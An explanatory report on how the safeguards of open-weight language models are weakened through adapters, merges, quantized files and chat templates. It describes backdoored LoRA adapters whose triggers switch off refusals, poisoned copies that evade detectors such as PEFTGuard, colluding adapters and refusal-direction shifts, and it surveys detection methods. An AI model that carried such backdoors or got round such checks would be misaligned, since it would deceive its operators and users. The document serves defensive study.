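# Adapters, merges, calibration sets, distillation data and configuration files as ways to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models

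## What is shipped with an open-weight model, and how its safeguards can be lost

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite are families of open-weight language models. A language model writes by predicting one token after another, where a token is a word or piece of a word identified by a number. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them by further training on a smaller body of examples.

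Developers train a model, partly through fine-tuning, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Other safeguards operate outside the model, including rules that an operator places before the conversation and filters that check inputs and outputs. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all of these safeguards, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. The trained refusals are encoded in the weights, which anyone who has a copy can alter, and the company's filters aren't included with them.

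Most people who run an open-weight model add to it, combine it with other models, compress it, or load it with settings from another source. A secondary artifact is anything other than the developer's original weights that shapes how the model behaves in use or goes into making a derivative of it. People exchange these artifacts on hubs, which are platforms for sharing models and datasets. The largest hub is Hugging Face. The person who uses an artifact usually doesn't know the person who made or last edited it.

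### From the developer's release to a laptop

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's weights, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen had descendants, but the tree ran to five generations. Someone who picks a model from the last generation may be running the work of several people besides IBM.

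The tree starts with the developer's repository, the folder of files behind a model's page on the hub. It holds the weights, a configuration file that describes the shape of the network, and the tokenizer, which is the table and rules that convert text to token numbers and back. It also holds the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with marks to show whose turn is whose. A model card describes the training and the intended uses. At this stage, confirming that the account belongs to the developer is a fairly good check.

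A company that wants a customer-service assistant, or a hobbyist who wants better fiction, may then fine-tune the model. The training examples may be distillation data, meaning the outputs of one model (the teacher) used to train another (the student). Fine-tuning produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the original weights. The usual kind of adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 needs about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts an adapter for Llama-2-7B at about 10 megabytes and the model itself at 14 gigabytes. This difference in size largely explains why people swap adapters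 so freely. A user can read an adapter's card and try it on its advertised task but, as Liu and colleagues point out, cannot tell by inspecting the weights directly whether someone has tampered with them.

Some fine-tunes are later used in merges. A merge combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. The merge recipe lists the source models, their proportions and the method. The Granite tree contains no merges, and Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. If the maker publishes the recipe, the user can look up each source model, though each has its own history to check.

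Models run on laptops are usually quantized copies. Llama-2-7B takes up 14 gigabytes because each of its seven billion weights occupies two bytes. Quantizing it to half a byte per weight shrinks it to about 3.5 gigabytes but rounds nearly every weight. Some quantization methods run sample texts, called the calibration set, through the model to determine which rounding errors matter. The most common output format is GGUF, which stores the weights, tokenizer and chat template in a single file.

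Developers mostly release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the quantized files that people run, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Even Qwen, which does publish some GGUF files, accounts for only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own mid-year report. An ordinary laptop user therefore almost always runs a file that someone other than the developer handled last.

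Before downloading a model, a user can judge it by its model card, the uploader's name and the number of earlier downloads. Fogel and colleagues observe that people treat a high download count as an informal sign of safety. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that the cards of roughly 30% of derivative models contain wording such as "automatically generated". A third of all models had no card. A tag in the repository's metadata identifies the parent model, as declared by the uploader. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of the pairs, mostly with fewer restrictions on the child, so a derivative's licence can omit the original developer's ban on certain uses.

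In the last step, the program that runs the model, called the runtime, loads the file into memory. Before every reply, it passes the conversation through the chat template, converts the result to tokens and feeds them to the model. Users see only a chat window, and according to Fogel and colleagues, most assume the template only formats the conversation. A careful user will try a few prompts, which will expose a broken model but not one that misbehaves only in particular circumstances.

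### What a file can do when it loads

Model weights come as tensors, which are grids of numbers, and for years the standard way to save them was pickle, Python's built-in format for writing objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and a program that loads the file carries them out. These instructions can call any function that Python can reach, including functions that read private files or open a network connection, so loading a stranger's pickle file amounts to running their code. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* singles out pickle for this reason and adds that a feature of Keras, a machine-learning library, allows the same thing.

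A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. Its header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, the raw numbers follow, and the program copies them into memory. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file whose listed tensors do not fill it exactly, which leaves no room for hidden data.

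A GGUF file has no pickle instructions, but it can carry data unrelated to the model, because runtimes read only the byte ranges that the header points to. It also contains a program, the chat template. Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ execute the template in a restricted engine without Python, so the classic template attacks that reach the operating system do not work there. The template can still change the text given to the model.

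Safetensors weights do not make a whole repository safe, either. Some models come with their own Python files, which the loading library will run if the user permits it. The safetensors format also protects only the computer. Weights retrained to remove the model's refusals load from a safetensors file just as the originals do.

### How many models, adapters and quantized copies there are

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 by Düzgün's count, about three-quarters more than the 1.86 million in the data Laufer and colleagues published in August 2025. Software agents now account for part of the growth. Clients identifying themselves as agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn review.

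Quantized copies are harder to count, because Hugging Face has no single flag for them. *Learning From the Best*, a November 2026 study of what makes models popular, had to search names and tags for telltale terms, as other studies probably do. GGUF files are easier to find. Fogel and colleagues put them at about 180,000 repositories and more than 1.8 million files in April 2026, or 89.5% of quantized distributions on the hub, which would imply some 200,000 quantized repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories by late November, a figure from the same scan as Düzgün's.

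The number of adapters is known only roughly. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (February 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of LoRAs on the hub. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (November 2026) cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, in which the most popular tenth accounted for 94.2% of downloads.

Model downloads are even more concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Repository counts therefore exaggerate how many people any given tampered upload is likely to reach. They also hide how much users depend on a few busy intermediaries. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to the hub's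 mid-year report as quoted by Constellation Research. A fault in the builds from an account of that size would reach many users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7% of model downloads to models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation.

### Covert tampering, open removal and accidental erosion

Safeguards can disappear from a model in three ways, which differ in what the uploader intended and what the user knows.

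Covert tampering means weakening a model's safeguards and passing the artifact off as ordinary. The crude version removes refusals without disclosing it. A subtler version installs a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical adapter that answers health questions very well but recommends one company's brand whenever a certain symptom comes up. A trigger could just as easily switch off a refusal. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. A high rate matters little unless the model also behaves normally without the trigger, because an adapter that does its advertised job badly will not spread.

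In open removal, the uploader states that the model's safeguards have been removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which all signal that someone has removed the safety training or filters. People who download these models are not deceived, so the concern is how they, or anyone else with access, then use them.

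Safeguards can also erode by accident, without anyone wanting an uncensored model. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety mechanisms. This is plausibly because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce refusals, and training on, say, accounting examples does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. The wrong chat format can also weaken safeguards, even if the weights are unchanged. Fogel and colleagues cite a study called ChatBug, in which a mismatch between the chat format in use and the one from training led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

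An artifact can move from one of these groups to another as people share it. For example, a hobbyist might merge an openly uncensored model into a general assistant and forget to mention it on the model card. The safeguards were first removed openly and the hobbyist meant no harm, but the next user knows as little about the removal as the victim of an attack would.

### Malware is a separate problem

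An artifact can also harm the computer it is downloaded to, and most reported incidents on model hubs are of this sort. The malware steals passwords, mines cryptocurrency or lets an outsider control the machine, and it does not need a working model. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reported in October that fake Qwen2 models were mining cryptocurrency for their makers, and that one of the most popular contained no neural network. A month later, the security company JFrog found a supposed fine-tune of Llama whose files were a credential-stealing program. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

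A model with weakened safeguards may cause harm without running any hostile code on the user's computer. The harm comes through the text it writes or, if it works as an agent with access to tools, through the actions it takes. Safe file formats and malware scanners help against hostile code but do very little against this kind of harm. To guard against it, the user would have to test the model's behaviour or know its provenance, meaning verifiable information about who made the artifact, from what, and whether it has changed since. The two problems can overlap, as in the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026, whose altered chat templates delivered or launched hostile code.

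It is unclear why malware dominates the reports. Attackers may prefer it because stolen credentials and mined coins bring in money directly. But malware is also much easier to catch, because it leaves behind suspicious code and network traffic, while a model that gives bad answers on one topic does not.

### Four grades of evidence

Published claims about weakened safeguards rest on very different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to slide from one kind to another.

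Malicious artifacts found on a public hub, such as the five GGUF models, are the best evidence that a threat is real. They are weaker evidence of its scale than the headlines suggest, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The 2,428 downloads of those models are therefore an upper limit on the number of users affected.

People openly publish and use other artifacts, such as the uncensored models. Their existence and the intent behind them are clear, so the argument is about their consequences.

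Much of the research has shown attacks only in experiments. Liu and colleagues, for example, built backdoored adapters, ran them on test models and measured the result. Such work shows that an attack succeeds under its assumptions, usually including that the victim chooses the attacker's file over thousands of others, but it cannot show that anyone has tried the attack in practice. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a competent backdoor does nothing visible until its trigger appears, and few people are looking for backdoors.

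Finally, some faults are unintentional. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether each would work with the base model chosen for its family. Six passed. The main fault was a mismatch between adapter and base model, and some of the adapters that failed were sound but made for a neighbouring version. The audit shows that a user who matches an adapter to a model by family name alone is likely to get an incompatible pair, but it did not measure whether refusals were lost.

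## Adapters

When a runtime applies a LoRA adapter, it adds a correction to each weight matrix W that the adapter covers:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and their product is the same size as W. Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training adjusts only A and B.

At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, which together is 0.78% of the about 16.8 million in W. The product of A and B is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change every weight in W, but the low rank limits how varied the change can be. Each row of A responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, and the matching column of B is what the adapter adds to the output when that pattern is present. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs for each matrix it modifies, and a model like Llama 3.1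 8B has more than 200 matrices that an adapter can modify.

A user can keep the adapter as a separate file, or add the correction to W once and save the sum as a new model. The two versions behave almost identically, but nobody can detach the adapter from the second.

### Why so small a file can change refusals

Sixteen pairs per matrix can be enough to undo a developer's safety training, because an adapter that switches off refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous. The model learned whatever it knows about weapons or malware in its original training, and safety training mostly taught it when to decline.

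Refusal also seems to depend on something fairly simple inside the model. Researchers can record a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, then take the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction, called the refusal direction, that is closely tied to whether the model refuses. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) used this technique, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, to compare Llama 3.1 8B with and without various adapters. One clean adapter moved the refusal direction moderately, while five adapters with different kinds of backdoor all moved it much further. A single clean adapter is a weak control, since one trained on another harmless task might have moved the direction more. Still, the comparison fits the idea that an adapter can affect refusals by shifting a few directions rather than by changing the whole model.

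A backdoor must also stay inactive until its trigger appears, and the structure of a LoRA suits this well. If a row of A responds to the trigger and almost nothing else, the matching column of B adds almost nothing in ordinary use. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) reports roughly this pattern. At about 5% of the places where a backdoored adapter attaches to the model, activity stayed steady on clean inputs and spiked when the trigger was present.

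Low rank gives some protection against backdoors. Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, conclude that LoRA training resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters of different ranks on equally poisoned data and got an average attack success rate of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly varied. But someone building a malicious adapter also chooses its rank, so low rank mainly protects honest trainers whose data someone else has poisoned.

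### Why people try adapters from strangers

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the group's 2024 paper on shared adapters, argues that people have more reason to download a stranger's adapter than a stranger's whole model. For whole models, it largely accepts the common objection to backdoor research that nobody has a reason to download a backdoored model, since a stranger's model with no obvious advantage has to compete with tested releases from Meta or Alibaba. An adapter usually offers something the large developers don't, such as a particular fictional character for role-play, and no developer dominates adapter sharing as Meta and Alibaba dominate base models.

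Trying an adapter is also easy, because the file is small and several popular runtimes let users swap adapters while the base model stays loaded. Liu and colleagues add that much of the exchange happens outside the big hubs, in semi-private communities on services such as Discord. People there run role-play models on their own machines, where no company monitors the conversation or can step in if it turns harmful.

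Users may also trust an adapter more than they should because they trust its base model. The base model comes from a known developer and, as Lelle notes, anyone can check its weights against a published hash (a short fingerprint of the file), but that check doesn't cover what the adapter adds.

This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what users do. Downloads are so concentrated on the most popular adapters that an attacker would need either one of those or a great many obscure ones. Two of the main attack studies correspond to these strategies.

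### Backdoors in adapters that still work

In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues poisoned a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B so that it would insert a company's name into answers about a competitor, which it did 85% of the time. With the poisoned adapter, the model scored 19.4% on a programming test, compared with 19.8% with the clean adapter and 17.4% with none, so a user would still have seen most of the promised improvement. In a similar mathematics adapter, removing one type of layer cut the insertion rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score, which suggests that the backdoor and the mathematical skill were stored largely in separate parts of the file.

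*LoRATK* uses this separation by training a backdoor into a separate adapter, then combining it arithmetically with adapters for useful tasks, with no further training. One backdoor adapter could therefore contaminate many others with almost no extra work, which an attacker would need to cover thousands of niche interests.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor, which make the model comply with harmful requests, become hostile, or refuse harmless requests. The first matters most for safeguards and was also the easiest to carry over. With the simplest way of combining adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, it worked 98% of the time on average, while the other two, in their original form, worked 0.6% and 7.2% of the time. The researchers needed a more elaborate method to make all three reliable.

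*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025; NDSS security conference, 2026) describes an attacker who republishes a poisoned copy of an existing adapter. This attacker has the adapter's weights and documentation but not its training data, so the researchers generated substitute data with another language model. They then blended a heavily poisoned version with the original, keeping the original wherever it mattered most to the adapter's task. They did this to six public adapters, most of them for Llama 2, a 2023 model.

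The table gives the results in percent. For *LoRATK* it shows the version of the attack that its researchers recommend.

| Study | Adapter | Task score, clean | Task score, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| | Coding, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6 |
| | Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
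| | Commonsense questions, Mistral 7B | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6 |
| | Coding, Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4 |
| | Medical questions, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Toxic-text classifier | 93.1 | 95.4 | 82.4 |
| | Chat assistant | 83.0 | 81.6 | 78.2 |
| | Personal-data masker | 95.7 | 96.3 | 76.6 |
| | Medical advice | 64.9 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| | Database queries | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.5 |

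The Llama and Mistral results come from different trigger schemes, so the gap between them on commonsense questions may not be due to the models. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack on Qwen2.5-14B, where it succeeded about 97% of the time. The sixth adapter in the study by Chen and colleagues writes satirical news in Russian. Its backdoor succeeded 94% of the time, and the adapter became slightly better at predicting text.

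How much performance a poisoned adapter loses depends on the task. On commonsense questions, the poisoned Llama adapter lost less than three points and still scored far above the bare model's 70.4. The coding adapters lost about a fifth of their score or more, which a user could notice by running the standard benchmark. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran the attack, found a negligible loss in task performance, but it used a commonsense task, one of the more favourable cases for the attack.

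The copies made by Chen and colleagues kept their accuracy better, and two scored higher than the originals. The poisoned copy of the toxic-text classifier was more accurate than the original, so someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would choose the copy.

Their weak point is false triggers, where the backdoor fires without the trigger. This happened in 6.8% of tests with the toxic-text classifier but in about a third with the chat and medical adapters. The rate fell as the test inputs became less like the real trigger, so an ordinary user might see fewer misfires than these tests did. A more aggressive variant raised attack success on the chat adapter to 93.9%, but it also misfired in 74.9% of tests and lowered the task score to 71.5%.

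*LoRATK* and the causal-guided study both aim to preserve the adapter's performance on its advertised task. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes this central to its design. Training for several useful tasks and an attack at once tends to worsen one or the other, because the goals pull the weights in different directions. The paper's method reduces this conflict. Compared with earlier LoRA attacks, it reports a 16.0% improvement in attack success over the best of them and an average improvement of 16.5% on the useful tasks.

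Adapters for image generators can be abused in similar ways. *Customization under Fire* describes how a malicious user could use sharing sites such as Civitai and Liblib to spread adapters that look harmless but carry hidden functions.

### What the victim has to do

The attack in *LoRATK* requires the victim to download an adapter for its advertised skill, attach it to the right base model and eventually type the trigger. Liu and colleagues argue that the last step is plausible because nearly any phrase can serve as a trigger, including a common one such as a politician's name. This is convincing for a backdoor that spreads propaganda, but less so for one that switches off refusals, because a person chatting privately with a model on a laptop has to make a harmful request before a missing refusal matters. The danger is greater where an organisation runs the adapter for other people, because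 an outsider who knows the trigger can get answers that the operator believes the model will refuse.

The causal-guided attack depends on the victim picking the copy over the original. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen if attackers spread copies widely, since users care mostly about whether an adapter works and is easy to get. But the original already has downloads and a reputation, and a near-identical copy gives users little reason to switch. *JailbreakLoRA* assumes a victim who downloads an adapter from a sharing platform to improve the model at particular tasks, and the adapter's gains on those tasks are meant to make the download more likely.

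Lelle describes a developer who wants to protect an application from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. The developer downloads an adapter that turns a small model into a detector of such texts, confirms that it does well on a standard test, and installs it. Lelle poisoned a small share of the training examples for such an adapter, built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapter classified every malicious text as benign when the trigger was present, but its accuracy stayed at around 95% when the trigger was absent.

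In Lelle's scenario the adapter is itself a safeguard, as are the toxic-text classifier and the personal-data masker that Chen and colleagues poisoned. The attacker doesn't need the victim to type anything, because the detector exists to read text from outsiders. This seems the easiest scenario in these studies to profit from, although the developer must still choose the attacker's adapter.

### Screening an adapter without running it

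*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that defenders can inspect and remove an adapter as a separate component, whereas tampering with the base weights may leave nothing separate to remove. For a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters, the inspection that needs the least compute would examine only the numbers in each file. Defenders also wouldn't need to know which backdoor trigger to try.

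Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from a plausible guess about what a backdoor looks like in those numbers. An adapter trained on honest data learns many things at once. A simple backdoor ties one cue to one response, so a single direction of change ought to dominate. The strengths of the different directions are the singular values of BA, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down. Two of the detector's measures summarise how unequal they are:

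E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

H = −(π₁ log π₁ + … + πᵣ log πᵣ), where πᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the total

If sixteen singular values are all equal, E, the largest value's share of the total, is 0.06 and H, the entropy, is 2.77. If the largest accounts for 90% of the total and the others split the rest evenly, E rises to 0.9 and H falls to about 0.6. The detector also uses two measures of the size of the change and one of how far its extreme entries stand out. It computes all five measures for each of four matrices and feeds the 20 numbers to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

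The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each classifier correctly labeled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

This result is strong, but the test was easy. The researchers made all the adapters themselves, and the poisoned ones in the test used the same two types of trigger as those in the training set. In the adapters that the paper analyses most closely, the backdoor makes the model output a fixed word, which is a very narrow response. A backdoor that turns off refusals on many subjects may leave a less concentrated mark. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they describe robustness against an attacker who does know as an open problem.

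The test was also small for its intended use. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. Even a 1% rate would mean well over a thousand false alarms across the adapters on Hugging Face.

Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, an older detector of this type trained on adapter weights, on their poisoned copies. The attack was new to PEFTGuard, which classified every copy as clean. They attribute this partly to the blending step, which leaves no backdoor that the detector can cleanly isolate in the weights. *Z-PEFT* (August 2026) tries to avoid this weakness by training a detector on singular values instead of raw weights, on the theory that singular values contain less information about any one attack, so the detector has less to memorise.

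A detector that works on one base model can also fail on another. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle found that a single statistic, which measures how much the size of the weight changes varies across the adapter's parts, perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. Its AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the 7B model in the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70. At the larger size, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did.

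On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, close to guessing, though several related ones separated the adapters perfectly. That test used only six adapters, and the 7B test had only four clean ones, so the exact figures are unreliable. On the original model, the cut-off set for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to fix because every adapter's configuration file states its rank.

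Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues saw something similar when they compared 2,104 adapters across their three model families. An adapter's statistics depended more on its model family than on whether it contained a backdoor. Poisoning shifted the statistics within each family, but the researchers found no universal signature of a poisoned adapter. To screen adapters by their weights, a hub would therefore need a labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters for every base model it covers, and probably for each size. Building these collections is feasible for the few dozen most popular models but seems unrealistic for the rest.

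A language model also seems unable to replace the statistics, at least when it works from a short summary. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a one-page description of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. The reviewer caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, but it caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates of other kinds and raised no false alarms on 80 clean ones. One table on the page was empty for the LoRA adapters because it covered a part of the network that they leave unchanged, so the failure may have more to do with that page than with adapters in general.

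### Watching what an adapter does

The same AI reviewer did much better when given a comparison of the models' outputs instead. It flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. A script using the same comparison caught 25 backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It adds various short phrases to the start of test inputs and checks whether any of them, or many of them, change the adapter's verdict unusually often. This can work without the exact trigger, because the backdoors in the experiment also reacted to phrases they had not been trained on. One backdoor fired 96% of the time on other phrases that shared its trigger's key word, but only 17% of the time on phrases that shared only its structure. A defender therefore needs to include the key word in the test phrases.

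When the test phrases included words close to the trigger, the detector separated a group of 34 adapters perfectly. Without such words, its AUC was about 0.92, and it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Unlike the weight statistic, it worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B with the cut-offs set on the first model. On Llama, however, the backdoor became tied to a different and much more common word in the same trigger. The detector carried over less well to another trigger, made of ordinary words, on which one of its two measures failed completely.

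Wrong answers are easy to recognise in these experiments because the classifier has only two possible answers, but a model that writes free text is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues tested LLMScan, a detector that analyses a model's internal computation as it runs, on their poisoned adapters. It detected 89% of the poisoned personal-data maskers and 72% of the toxic-text classifiers, but only about a quarter of the poisoned medical adapters and fewer of the chat adapters. The medical and chat adapters were triggered by a topic rather than a particular sentence.

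Obidov and Guo's method is meant for people who want to use an adapter they can't fully trust. It detects the spikes of activity described earlier and rejects the individual inputs that cause them, instead of judging whether the whole adapter is malicious. In their tests, it rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs and few clean ones. The adapter has to stay separate from the base model, because combining the two dilutes the signal, so users who save the combined weights for convenience can't use the method.

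People often load several adapters at once, so inspecting each one separately can miss harmful combinations. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that appear harmless individually but suppress refusals when combined.

### Whether anyone has found one in use

None of these studies reports finding a covertly backdoored language-model adapter in use, and no such case appears to be public. The researchers made the poisoned adapters themselves for their experiments. Some backdoored adapters are publicly available, but with a warning. For example, the model card for one adapter on FriendliAI, a platform for running models, labels it as backdoored and gives the trigger.

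Attackers may not have bothered. Planting a backdoor in an adapter takes some skill, and the attacker then has to wait for the right person to install it. But the detection research gives little reason to be confident that anyone would have noticed a backdoored adapter. Both Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Lelle tested their detectors on adapters they had trained for the purpose, not on those other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. Scanning those uploads would be more informative than another attack paper, even if the detector raised many false alarms. Following up the alarms would take the most time, since confirming a backdoor usually means finding its trigger.

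## Merged models and merge recipes

The arithmetic that combines adapters also works on complete models. Suppose a developer publishes a base model with weights θ₀, and other people fine-tune it into versions with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Subtracting the base weights from one of these versions leaves its task vector, which contains everything the fine-tuning changed:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is simply the low-rank correction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that adding several task vectors to the base gives a model that can do all of the tasks, sometimes better than the models fine-tuned for each one. The merged weights are

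θ′ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

The person doing the merge chooses each λ, which sets how much of that model's change to include. If the λs sum to one, the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. The models must share an architecture.

This simple method is called task arithmetic, and several other methods modify the task vectors before adding them. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where two models change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. SLERP, which handles only two models at a time, interpolates between their weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

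### What a recipe records

MergeKit, a popular merging tool from Arcee AI, reads the merge recipe from a short text file. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the program loads each source model, matches the tensors by name and applies the chosen method. MergeKit doesn't merge the models' configuration files. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a web version on Hugging Face, where a user uploads a recipe or picks a ready-made one, clicks a button and gets the merged model in a repository.

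*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes two recipes that combine a DeepSeek reasoning model with a fine-tune called SFT-v1, on top of Llama 3.1 70B. The first gives DeepSeek a weight of 0.2 and SFT-v1 a weight of 0.6, and the second swaps these weights. Both also specify the merge method (a form of DARE), the share of each task vector to keep, the number format and the model that supplies the tokenizer.

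Neither recipe includes a hash or version number for its source models. If someone replaced the files behind one of the model names, the recipe would look the same but produce a different model. A reader also can't tell from a recipe whether the source models refuse harmful requests, because it contains no information about their behavior.

### Losing refusals by dilution

A toy example shows how a merge can lose refusals without anyone intending it. Suppose a single number measures how strongly a model leans towards refusing a harmful request, and the model refuses whenever the number is above zero. One parent scores +2. The other, whose fine-tuning wore away its refusals, scores −3. If merging simply averages the scores, an equal merge gives

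0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

and the merged model complies. A 70/30 merge in favour of the first parent gives

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = +0.5

and the merged model still refuses. The balance tips when the first parent's share falls below 60%. Someone who adjusts the proportions to get better mathematics scores could cross that line and see only that the mathematics had improved.

In real networks, a model's tendency to refuse varies from request to request, so a merge can keep some refusals and lose others. The weights also act through many layers, and the combined effect of two changes generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023), a study of models that handle images and text, concluded that task arithmetic works because of weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector mostly affects only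 its own task. Refusals seem hard to separate in this way, because a dangerous chemistry question involves both chemistry and safety.

A merged model can be safer or less safe than both of its parents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* before testing an attack. Two Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 3.1% and 8.1% of test prompts, while their merged model did so for 1.9%. Two Llama 3 models gave harmful answers to 1.0% and 1.9%, while their merged model did so for 3.1%. The differences are small, but if merging simply averaged the parents' rates, both merged models would have scored between their parents.

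### One bad parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) describe *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* as the first study of how merging affects safety training. They paired general assistants with public specialist models: Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics model, and Llama 3 8B with OpenBioLLM, a medical model. They then sent each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and had a classifier judge the answers.

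Mistral answered safely 91.5% of the time and MAmmoTH 64.8%. Llama 3 answered safely 97.9% of the time and OpenBioLLM 48.3%. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from the merged models under three ways of setting the merge proportions: an extensive manual search, an automatic search for the best answers to specialist questions, and the same automatic search with examples of refusals added.

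| Parents | Method | Manual search | Specialist questions | Specialist questions and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| | DARE with TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| | DARE with TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
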